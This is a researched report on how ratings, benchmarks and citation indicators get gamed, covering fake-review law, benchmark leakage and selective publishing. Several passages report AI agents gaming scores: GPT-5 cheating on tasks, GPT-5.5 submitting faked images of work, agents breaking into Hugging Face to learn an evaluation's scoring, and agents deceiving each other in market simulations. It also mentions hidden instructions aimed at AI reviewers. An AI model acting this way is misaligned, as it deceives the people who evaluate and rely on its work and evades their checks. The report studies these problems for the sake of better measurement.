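In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a specific rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists the practices it prohibits:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection
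- company-controlled review sites that pose as independent
- suppressing reviews through intimidation or misleading selection
- misusing fake signs of social media influence, such as bought followers or likes

The last item is the closest to a fake GitHub star, though it is less clear whether a star counts as social media influence.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). If a court treated each of the 17 false reviews as a separate violation, the seller could owe about $900,000. But if only one such seller in a thousand had to pay that amount, the expected cost would be about $900, which could be less than the profit from a better rating.

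There have been few cases so far. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which were not findings that anyone had broken the rule. DLA Piper (2025) reports that on the same day, the agency found an AI company not responsible for false reviews, despite an earlier settlement.

The first penalties came in 2026. One case was against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. The FTC alleged that the company's employees had written reviews, that customers had received free products or discounts for five-star ones, and that bots ran fake social media profiles for TruHeight. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its principals need to pay only $750,000 because they can't afford more. In May the government sued Premium Home Service for, among other things, posting five-star reviews of nonexistent local repair businesses.

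A much larger settlement followed in November, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. The FTC's allegations also covered delivery times and the origin of cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*), so the sum does not show the penalty for misleading reviews alone. Shein did not admit liability.

UK law has banned fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews and misleading star ratings since April 2025. The CMA can, without going to court, decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five businesses, which TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* describes as the first formal fake-review cases under the new law.

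Two of those investigations concern how companies handle genuine reviews. The CMA is examining whether the food delivery service Just Eat's system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' ratings, and whether the car marketplace Autotrader left out one-star reviews that another company, Feefo, had moderated. When the CMA announced the cases, it had not concluded that any of the businesses broke the law.

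The CMA reached more companies through softer measures. It checked more than 100 businesses that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 of them, and 90% made changes. Under older legislation, it also secured commitments from Amazon and Google to improve how they find and remove fake reviews. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers and, since April, had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. Those totals cover all kinds of consumer protection, so they don't show how much the CMA has fined companies over reviews.

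The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says the same consumer rules apply to AI agents as to other products and services. The UK ban on fake reviews treats posting them as automatically unfair, so a shop owner may have little defense even if an agent posted them unasked. The ban will affect how owners supervise their agents only if regulators can trace a fake review to the business that gained from it.

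## AI benchmarks and the difference between a higher score and a better system

Customers compare AI agents by their public benchmark scores, much as shoppers compare products by their star ratings. Suppose the old version of a system solved 60% of a benchmark's tasks and the new version solves 70%. The new version may be better, but it could also have gained those ten points in three other ways.

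| Why the score rose | Is the system better at the tasks? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The system improved | Yes | The gain also appears on new tests and in real work |
| Test answers leaked into its training | No | The score drops on new questions of the same difficulty |
| The developer tried many versions and published the best result | Less than the score suggests | Someone retests the published version or counts the unpublished ones |
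| The system satisfied the scoring rule without doing the tasks | No | Someone inspects the work as well as the score |

Several of these can contribute to the same ten points, and the published score doesn't show how much each one added.

### Leaked answers

Many benchmarks are on the public web, and developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, so a model may already have been trained on a benchmark's questions and answers. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether this was accidental contamination or deliberate manipulation.

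A small leak of test answers can change a benchmark ranking. If a model can solve 70% of the tasks unaided and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of all the tasks, it will score 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. It will rank above a model that can solve 74% unaided and has memorized no answers.

Developers can search their training data for the test's wording, although this misses questions that someone has paraphrased or translated. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data. They can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops, but the new questions might just be harder. An older model, whose training ended before the benchmark came out, can help separate the two explanations. The figures here are invented:

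| | Published questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Newer model | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

The older model can't have been trained on the published questions, so its drop suggests that the new questions are about 5 points harder. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, leakage accounts for the other 10 points of the newer model's drop.

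This check would not catch a developer who drills a model on similar questions without using the real ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. The model would score just as well on new questions of the same kind, because it has become better at them. The score would mislead only people who take it as a sign of ability at other work.

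### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LMArena, ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few developers had tested several private versions of a model on LMArena and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The Decoder reports that Google tested 10 and Amazon 7 between January and March 2025. Cohere, an AI developer whose researchers took part in the study, says the study covered 2 million votes on 243 models. Cohere competes with the companies that the study criticizes, but LMArena does not dispute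 that it allows private testing.

Singh and colleagues estimated by simulation that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. Most of that gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the versions, because luck alone would produce a much smaller one. LMArena gives one model's score as 1069 ± 27, which implies a standard error of about 14 points if the range is a 95% confidence interval. With that much noise, the best of ten identical models would on average score about 21 points too high, and the best of 27 about 28 points too high.

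Making ten versions of a model and releasing the one people like best is normal product development, but the score becomes misleading if the developer releases a different version. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot optimized for the leaderboard, and the unoptimized model scored significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

The study also tested the site directly by submitting the same model twice, and the two entries scored 1069 and 1054. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. This is probably right, since two identical models with that much uncertainty would differ by about 14 points on average. But a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from this noise.

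LMArena also denies favoring large companies. It says any developer may submit as many public and private versions as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models. Even if the site applies this rule fairly, a small company with one model can't pick the best of several versions. Singh and colleagues describe the policy as undisclosed, and a developer who doesn't know about private testing can't benefit from it.

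LMArena (2025) updated its leaderboard policy on 27 May, about a month after the study appeared. A site can remove the part of the gain that comes from luck by scoring the released version only on votes cast after private testing ends. Publishing the number of versions tested privately would also help, because readers would trust a score of 1300 less if they knew it was the best of 27.

### Passing without doing the task

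An agent benchmark gives an AI system a task, such as fixing software or finding information on a website, and a program usually checks the result. Passing the check may be easier than doing the task.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight well-known benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

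The audit shows that an agent can score high on these benchmarks without any of the ability they are meant to measure. The team designed its agent to cheat, so the audit doesn't show that any company got its published score this way. Still, when a benchmark has this weakness, someone has to check how a system got its score before relying on that score.

An earlier audit, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, applied a 43-item checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had scoring that did not reliably show whether the system had succeeded, so at least four had both problems. One benchmark was scored partly by a language model, which did not catch the error in 45 + 8 = 63. Shortcuts raise the scores of systems that exploit them, while impossible tasks lower the scores of all systems that do not exploit shortcuts.

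AI systems sometimes exploit scoring rules even when nobody designed them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced while working on tasks and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

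Reviewing an AI model's reasoning catches cheating only if the reasoning reveals it. Otherwise, someone has to examine the finished work. In one test using real freelance projects, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only a reviewer who opened the 3D model and checked its geometry could tell.

AI judges are not yet good at this kind of inspection. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create that test, tried replacing its human reviewers with AI. Human reviewers had accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half, which would put both at around 20%. They ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how much work the models could do.

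### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems solve nearly all of it. If one system solves 485 of 500 tasks (97%) and another solves 490 (98%), the gap could easily be due to chance, even if one of them is far better at harder tasks.

Saturation can happen without any gaming, and it hides how good the best systems are, whereas gaming makes a system look better than it is. A score inflated by leaked answers falls on new questions of the same difficulty, but scores stay high if the test is saturated. Only harder questions will then show which systems are better.

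A saturated test can also help expose gaming. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible or have wrong answers in the key, a system that does everything correctly will score about 97%. One that scores 100% has probably seen the answer key or exploited the scoring.

METR ran into saturation with its best-known measure, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Such tasks can't distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon, because both would complete most of them. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

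METR has since added longer tasks, but they are expensive to create. Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and METR needs to time several people with the right skills to get a reliable average.

### Evidence that systems have improved

The freelance projects mentioned above belong to the Remote Labor Index, which is much harder to game than a test scored by a program. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Reviewers compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version.

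| Date | Best system | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Out of 240 projects, the number of acceptable results rose from 6 to about 99 in 13 months. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The ratio depends on which projects are in the index, and many of them may have been just beyond what AI could do in 2025, so the rise doesn't mean that AI became 16 times as capable.

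Some of the improvement came from how people set up the systems. In the July test, a second agent checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models were limited to $50. A client benefits from better work whether it comes from the model, the checking or the budget, but a comparison between models should keep the checking and the budget the same.

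The July test also shows how to handle missing results. US export controls interrupted it after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety calculated that if the model had failed the remaining 22, its score would still have been 14.6%, well above the next best model's 8.3%. Readers of most benchmark announcements can't do this calculation because they don't know how many results the developer left out.

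METR's latest results also support the view that the jump on the Remote Labor Index reflects a better system. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, almost five doublings. In a separate pre-release test, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks.

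Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but their weaker performance there is what one would expect if training works best on tasks that a program can check. If so, scores on checkable tasks are a good guide to how models perform on checkable work but a poorer guide to their performance on other work.

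Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. An employee with that record would do a lot of useful work but leave someone else to find and fix the rest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two that top Epoch's own index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

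These results are compatible with the 41.3%. A freelance project comes with written instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what colleagues want and where the relevant information is. The models have become much better at real work, but their benchmark scores still overstate how much of an office job they can do.

Unsolved problems in mathematics are perhaps the clearest evidence of improvement, because an answer that nobody knows can't leak into training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. Selective reporting also matters less for such problems. If a company published ten proofs but not its thousand failed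 attempts, readers would not know how often its system succeeds, but the ten proofs would still be correct.

### What a solved problem used to show

A correct proof can be a poor measure of progress in mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI companies harm the field by treating its problems as a benchmark. The declaration is by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. It appeared on 11 September, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

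The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea, until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can supply the solution without the rest of this process. The signatories worry that companies announce results too quickly to explain the methods or credit earlier work, and that large numbers of true-or-false answers could crowd out new ideas.

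Solving problems and understanding them used to go together because people could rarely solve a problem without understanding it. AI has weakened that connection, even when nobody cheats. A solved problem is still good evidence that an AI system can do difficult mathematics, but it is weaker evidence than before that mathematicians understand more than they did.

Gowers, also a Fields medalist, gives the best reply in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but not that solving problems is merely a means to understanding. He says this describes some mathematicians, but others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a way to do that. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their motives are wrong.

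This is a good answer to the word "only." If solving problems is partly a goal in itself, an AI proof achieves some of what mathematicians wanted, and the declaration overstates the loss. It is a weaker answer to the worry about what the community as a whole will understand, because people who love solving problems also learn from trying. Gowers recalls that at about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in number sequences that helped him years later. If machines solve the famous problems first, fewer people may make such attempts.

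In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long rewarded results by counting papers and citations. He thinks it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in the same article that mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully understood, so machine-made proofs give them more to build on. A machine-made proof is enough for someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't replace the methods a person might have learned by proving it.

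If solved problems no longer show that understanding has grown, mathematicians need another way to recognize it. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations," which show how someone might have thought of an idea and why the question was worth asking. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, acknowledges a personal bias but says he has no stake in how mathematicians assign credit because his career and funding are outside academia. He accepts that computers won't be able to check these explanations as they can formal proofs. Committees would have to read and judge them, which takes more time than counting theorems.

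## What changes when many agents optimize at once

Most of the experiments described so far involved one person or one AI system trying to raise one score. The larger worry is about thousands of agents doing this at the same time. The argument that they would erode public indicators has four premises:

1. AI agents make gaming nearly free.
2. Whoever games an indicator keeps most of the gain, while everyone who relies on it shares the harm.
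3. The cost of checking entries falls more slowly than the cost of producing them.
4. Agents act continuously, while the institutions that look after indicators act about once a year.

The argument concludes that indicators lose information faster than anyone repairs them. The premise about private gains is the most certain of the four, for the reasons in the example of the 1,000 researchers. There are exceptions, since someone who floods a conference with weak papers would mostly help strangers. The other three premises are less certain.

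### Is gaming nearly free?

Text now takes very little effort to produce. Wang and colleagues describe an automated system that produced 166 complete machine learning papers. In another demonstration, researchers generated three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, and similarity checks flagged none of them.

The 166 papers were mostly poor. Reviewers gave a sample of them an average score of 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11.4% of the sampled papers averaged 6 or more. Poor quality would hurt someone who wants acceptances, but a citation mill can still use these papers because citations from bad papers count as much as citations from good ones.

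Some entries also need more than text. A fake sale costs money, and sellers of fake reviews may still need human reviewers. Gaming a metric is therefore very easy on sites that accept any upload, and much harder where an entry needs a purchase, a trusted account or an editor's approval.

### Fraud was industrial before AI agents

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* who had accepted suspiciously many papers that were later called into question. They flagged 45, or 0.25% of the journal's editors. Those 45 had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retractions, and 25 of them had also written articles that the journal retracted.

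*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill articles in the past 20 years. Much of this fraud happened before language models could write a plausible paper.

This history is a good objection to the erosion argument. Hiring committees still use citation counts after two decades of organized fraud, so an indicator can evidently withstand a lot of it. But the older fraud often depended on corrupt editors who let papers through and on brokers who knew them. An agent can't easily replace a corrupt editor, so cheap agents should make the most difference at open sites, which have no editors.

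### Does checking keep up?

AI also makes checking easier, as the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references and AAAI's AI reviews showed. Conferences can hide markers in manuscripts that cause a language model to add a telltale phrase or citation to its review. Wang and colleagues reported that one kind of marker showed up in 98.6% of test reviews written by language models.

These successes mostly involve looking for something specific, such as a missing reference or a planted phrase. Judging whether a study is sound is harder. In a 2025 test with 91 confirmed errors from 83 published papers, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at least 93.9% of the problems each model reported were not among the confirmed errors. Newer models would probably do much better. In another experiment, 103 teams assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%,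 those that used AI as an assistant scored 91%, and those in which AI took the lead scored about 37%.

Detection is also only part of the work. Publishers had acted on very few of the papers that the *Lancet* audit flagged, and *Heliyon* took 18 months to review its own articles. AI has made suspicious entries much easier to find, but somebody still has to hear the author's side and decide what to do. The premise that checking lags behind therefore holds fairly well for those decisions, but only weakly for detection.

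### Yearly repairs and continuous damage

Suppose agents add 100 false entries to an index every month. The table shows the average number of false entries in the index once the pattern has settled.

| How often the owner cleans the index | Share of false entries removed each time | Average number present |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 90% | 733 |
| Once a year | 95% | 663 |
| Once a month | 90% | 61 |

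Cleaning more often helps far more than catching a few more entries each year, but the number of false entries levels off in every row. The index keeps getting worse only if false entries arrive at a growing rate or the owner misses a growing share of them. The four premises alone imply that the indicator will be worse than before, but not that it will deteriorate indefinitely.

According to Times Higher Education's *‘Sophisticated global networks’ undermining science, finds study*, the number of suspected paper-mill papers doubles every 18 months, compared with every 15 years for all papers. ZME Science's *A massive fraud ring is publishing thousands of fake studies* reports that retractions double every 3.5 years. If both trends continued, the number of suspected paper-mill papers per retraction would double about every 2.6 years.

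Retractions are increasing as well. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that retracted papers increased by 22% a year between 2000 and 2022, while publications increased by 6%. The growth in suspected paper mill papers is uncertain. Richardson (2025), lead author of the study that estimated this growth, warns that the collection of suspected papers is biased across fields and years, and that "paper mill" has no standard definition. Part of the increase may come from experts looking harder.

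The best reason to doubt the erosion argument is that a few owners can act for everyone. An owner can use one rule to cancel thousands of false entries that manipulators had to place individually. When Clarivate stopped counting citations from retracted papers, the change applied to more than 22,000 journals at once. However, the owner has to want to act, and Google Scholar has done little. Manipulators can also switch targets. Richardson and colleagues tracked an organization that advertised guaranteed publication in a list of journals that changed over time, and they concluded that such organizations evade delisting.

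### Would agents refuse to cheat?

Agents may decline to game a score. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, which discusses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

Refusals by agents protect better against gaming that nobody requested than against deliberate fraud. Someone looking for fake reviews can try one agent after another until one agrees, so nearly every available agent would have to refuse. A shop owner who only asked for a better rating will probably use a single agent. If 95% of agents raise ratings honestly, about 50 of 1,000 such shops will end up with fake reviews.

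Agents that compete for profit sometimes deceive one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed simulations in which 13 leading models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents' instructions were to make a profit and did not mention deception. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, with false claims the most common. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations. More capable models were no more or less likely to send them, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

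*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online store with AI buyers and sellers. Only the sellers knew the true quality of their products, and buyers' ratings appeared after a delay. When ratings were the only restraint, sellers advertised better products than they delivered, without being told to deceive. Letting sellers stake money on their claims reduced the deception. The experiment used one older model, GPT-4o, for every buyer and seller.

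Competition encourages deception only where deception helps agents win, and it doesn't always help. In the bidding experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived by default. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive, but GPT-5 didn't win more often.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

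A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different biographies, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful. Afterward, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items in each task. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with the second method.

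| Behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

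Nine of the ten rates rose after training; the exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Some of the other changes involve very few messages, such as Qwen's rise in product misrepresentation, which amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024.

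The training made the messages more persuasive. Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time. For elections, the paper's summary misleadingly pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in vote share with the training method that produced that rise.

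El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Product misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18%, and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

The results are relevant to public indicators because the simulated audience was in much the same position as someone reading star ratings. It saw only the messages and could not check them, so inventing a product feature could win votes without penalty. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might notice and punish this. They also trained each model on contests between its own messages, so the results show how selection by an audience can change a single model, but not what happens when many such models compete.

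### Rewriting pages to please an AI ranking

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by simulating authors who keep rewriting their pages to move up an AI ranking. One model ranked the documents that answered each query. The researchers identified five features that best distinguished the top 10%, such as length or the number of statistics. A second model then rewrote about 29% of the other documents to match those features, while keeping their facts. A third model judged quality. The cycle ran for 20 rounds in six areas, including retail, news and general web pages.

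In all six areas, resembling the top-ranked documents became a weaker sign of quality. For web pages, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and the average drop across the six areas was 0.07. When the second model instead rewrote documents toward randomly chosen features, the drop was much smaller or disappeared, so rewriting alone does not explain the result.

Document quality hardly changed in several areas and improved in retail, but the features that the ranking rewarded became less informative, as Goodhart's law would predict. The correlations were weak from the start, and the ranking model never changed, whereas a real search company would probably retrain it. Real competitors might also compete harder than the simulated ones, since *RLRF* (2025) trains agents to outrank rivals.

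### What numbers add beyond volume

A thousand agents can add a thousand times as many false entries as one, but having many agents also changes how they find weaknesses and how far one mistake spreads. For example, if 100 agents each have an independent 2% chance of discovering a hidden weakness in a ranking, the chance that at least one of them discovers it is about 87%.

| Agents | Chance that at least one finds the weakness | Average number that exploit it |
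|---|---|---|
| All different, and keep discoveries to themselves | 87% | 2 |
| All identical, and keep discoveries to themselves | 2% | 2 |
| All different, and share discoveries | 87% | 87 |

Identical agents either all find a weakness in a metric or all miss it, so failures are rarer but involve every agent at once. Sharing is much worse, because once one agent finds a weakness, all of them can use it. Agents can share what they find without planning to. In the July 2026 incident, METR found that agents working on separate tasks had shared a general way to cheat within hours. Agents may not need to exchange messages, because a public ranking shows everyone which entries are winning. In *CHASE*, simulated authors copied the winners without communicating.

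Bad behavior can also spread through retaliation. In the vending simulations, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when the email received was deceptive or otherwise misaligned. A 10% chance of a misaligned reply would become about 15%. This is an association, so the email may not have caused the reply. Collusion may be harder to sustain among different models. A study cited by Li and colleagues found this for agents that set prices.

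#### How similar are different agents?

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model make the same mistakes when they answer forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

independent forecasters = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation)

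For ten agents, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A thousand agents would still be worth less than 1.5. If such agents wrote reviews or rated products, a reader would learn little more from a thousand matching opinions than from one.

Models from different companies may be similar too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. This measure exaggerates the similarity. Two forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the answer was yes and too high whenever it was no. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline researchers choose.

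Similar agents are easier to catch in some ways. Identical reference lists exposed the papers on ResearchGate, and the recurring name Elena Vasquez helped expose the fake records on Zenodo. A manipulator who used many different models would leave fewer such patterns.

Similarity among evaluators is harder to defend against. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization that uses it but leave everyone worse off, because all the organizations make the same mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the discussion stage at ICLR 2025, where reviewers often revise their scores toward one another's, but gave the simulated reviewers no new information. The correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that deserved a place fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

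#### Learning from distorted scores

Agents can also learn from scores that other agents have distorted. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Scientific Judge, which learned people's research preferences from citation data. Its developers then used it to reward a second system for proposing new ideas. If citation mills had inflated the counts in that data, the second system could learn to propose ideas on whatever topics the mills wrote about. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be hard to notice because the ideas themselves would contain no false citations.

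A score can become misleading even if nobody distorts it on purpose. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a contest among 944 AI agents, found that in one game the ranking could mostly reflect how well an agent coped with its opponents' failures. An agent's rank therefore depended partly on which other agents had entered.

### Which links have researchers observed?

Wang and colleagues reviewed 230 sources about AI in scientific publishing, most of them from a search that ended in July 2026. They took care not to treat a laboratory demonstration as proof that something is common, or a new policy as proof that it works. The evidence is uneven:

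| Link | Example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the number of papers | Submissions to *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release | Observed at scale, though the size of AI's contribution is uncertain |
| Authors manipulate AI reviewers | An audit found 18 papers with hidden instructions to reviewers | Observed and reproduced in experiments; little evidence about final decisions |
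| Institutions respond | Conferences limit submissions and restrict reviewers' use of AI | Well documented, but few studies measure the effects |
| People adapt to the new rules | Rewriting a text can defeat AI detectors | Shown in experiments, rarely tracked in practice |
| Distorted records shape later AI systems | Developers train systems on past reviews and citations | Reuse observed; nobody has traced the full path |

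Even the well-documented links are uncertain. In one study of 2.1 million preprints, AI use was associated with 36% to 60% more papers per author. Authors counted as AI users from their first paper flagged by a detector, and someone who is already writing more papers is more likely to have one flagged. Critics found similar increases in simulations where AI had no effect on output.

The erosion argument depends heavily on the two links with the weakest evidence. If manipulators gave up when the rules changed, each repair would last. One study found that AI-assisted writing grew about equally at journals with and without AI policies, which suggests that the policies had little effect but doesn't prove it. Before-and-after studies of a single rule would be more informative. Human fraudsters adapt, as the organization that kept changing its list of journals did, and people with AI agents probably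 will too.

The erosion argument is convincing for indicators that count easily produced text, accept entries without review and have an owner with little reason to intervene. Google Scholar's citation totals meet all three conditions. The argument is weaker for impact factors, because Clarivate selects the journals and sometimes penalizes them, and weaker still for the Remote Labor Index, where people inspect the work.

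### Five forecasts

The failures below are forecasts. Each extends something that has already happened to citations, but nobody has shown that AI agents have caused any of these failures across a whole indicator.

| Forecast | Citation evidence it extends | Most exposed indicators | Early sign | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: scores rise without better work | Five suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations in Scopus than on Google Scholar | Google Scholar totals, GitHub stars, ratings of new sellers | The gap between open and selective indexes widens for ordinary authors | The gap stays stable for several years while use of agents grows |
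| Noise: scores say less about quality | Flagged cancer papers had more citations but fewer readers | Citation counts in small fields, AI rankings of web pages | Scores become worse at predicting independent assessments | Scores predict those assessments as well as before |
| Dilution: weak entries make selection less meaningful | Someone uploaded 1,655 fake records to Zenodo | Conference acceptances, open leaderboards | Acceptance rates hold steady while fresh reviewers rate accepted papers lower | Acceptance rates fall as the pool weakens |
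| False incrimination: someone frames a rival | A researcher with suspicious citations on SSRN denied ordering them | Records of junior researchers, ratings of small sellers | Payment or account records show that a rival placed the order | Investigations keep tracing orders to the people who benefited |
| Retreat: people stop trusting public measures and use private ones | Some universities avoid counting citations | AI benchmarks, citation counts used in hiring | Employers and funders replace public scores with private tests or referrals | They keep using public scores and make equally good choices |

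Inflation looks the most likely because it requires only cheaper versions of existing services. It is also the least harmful if everyone's score rises equally. Noise does more damage because some people gain much more than others. A possible early sign comes from ICLR, where acceptance has become a weaker predictor of later citations, according to a study cited by Wang and colleagues. This could mean that acceptance, citations, or both have become less informative.

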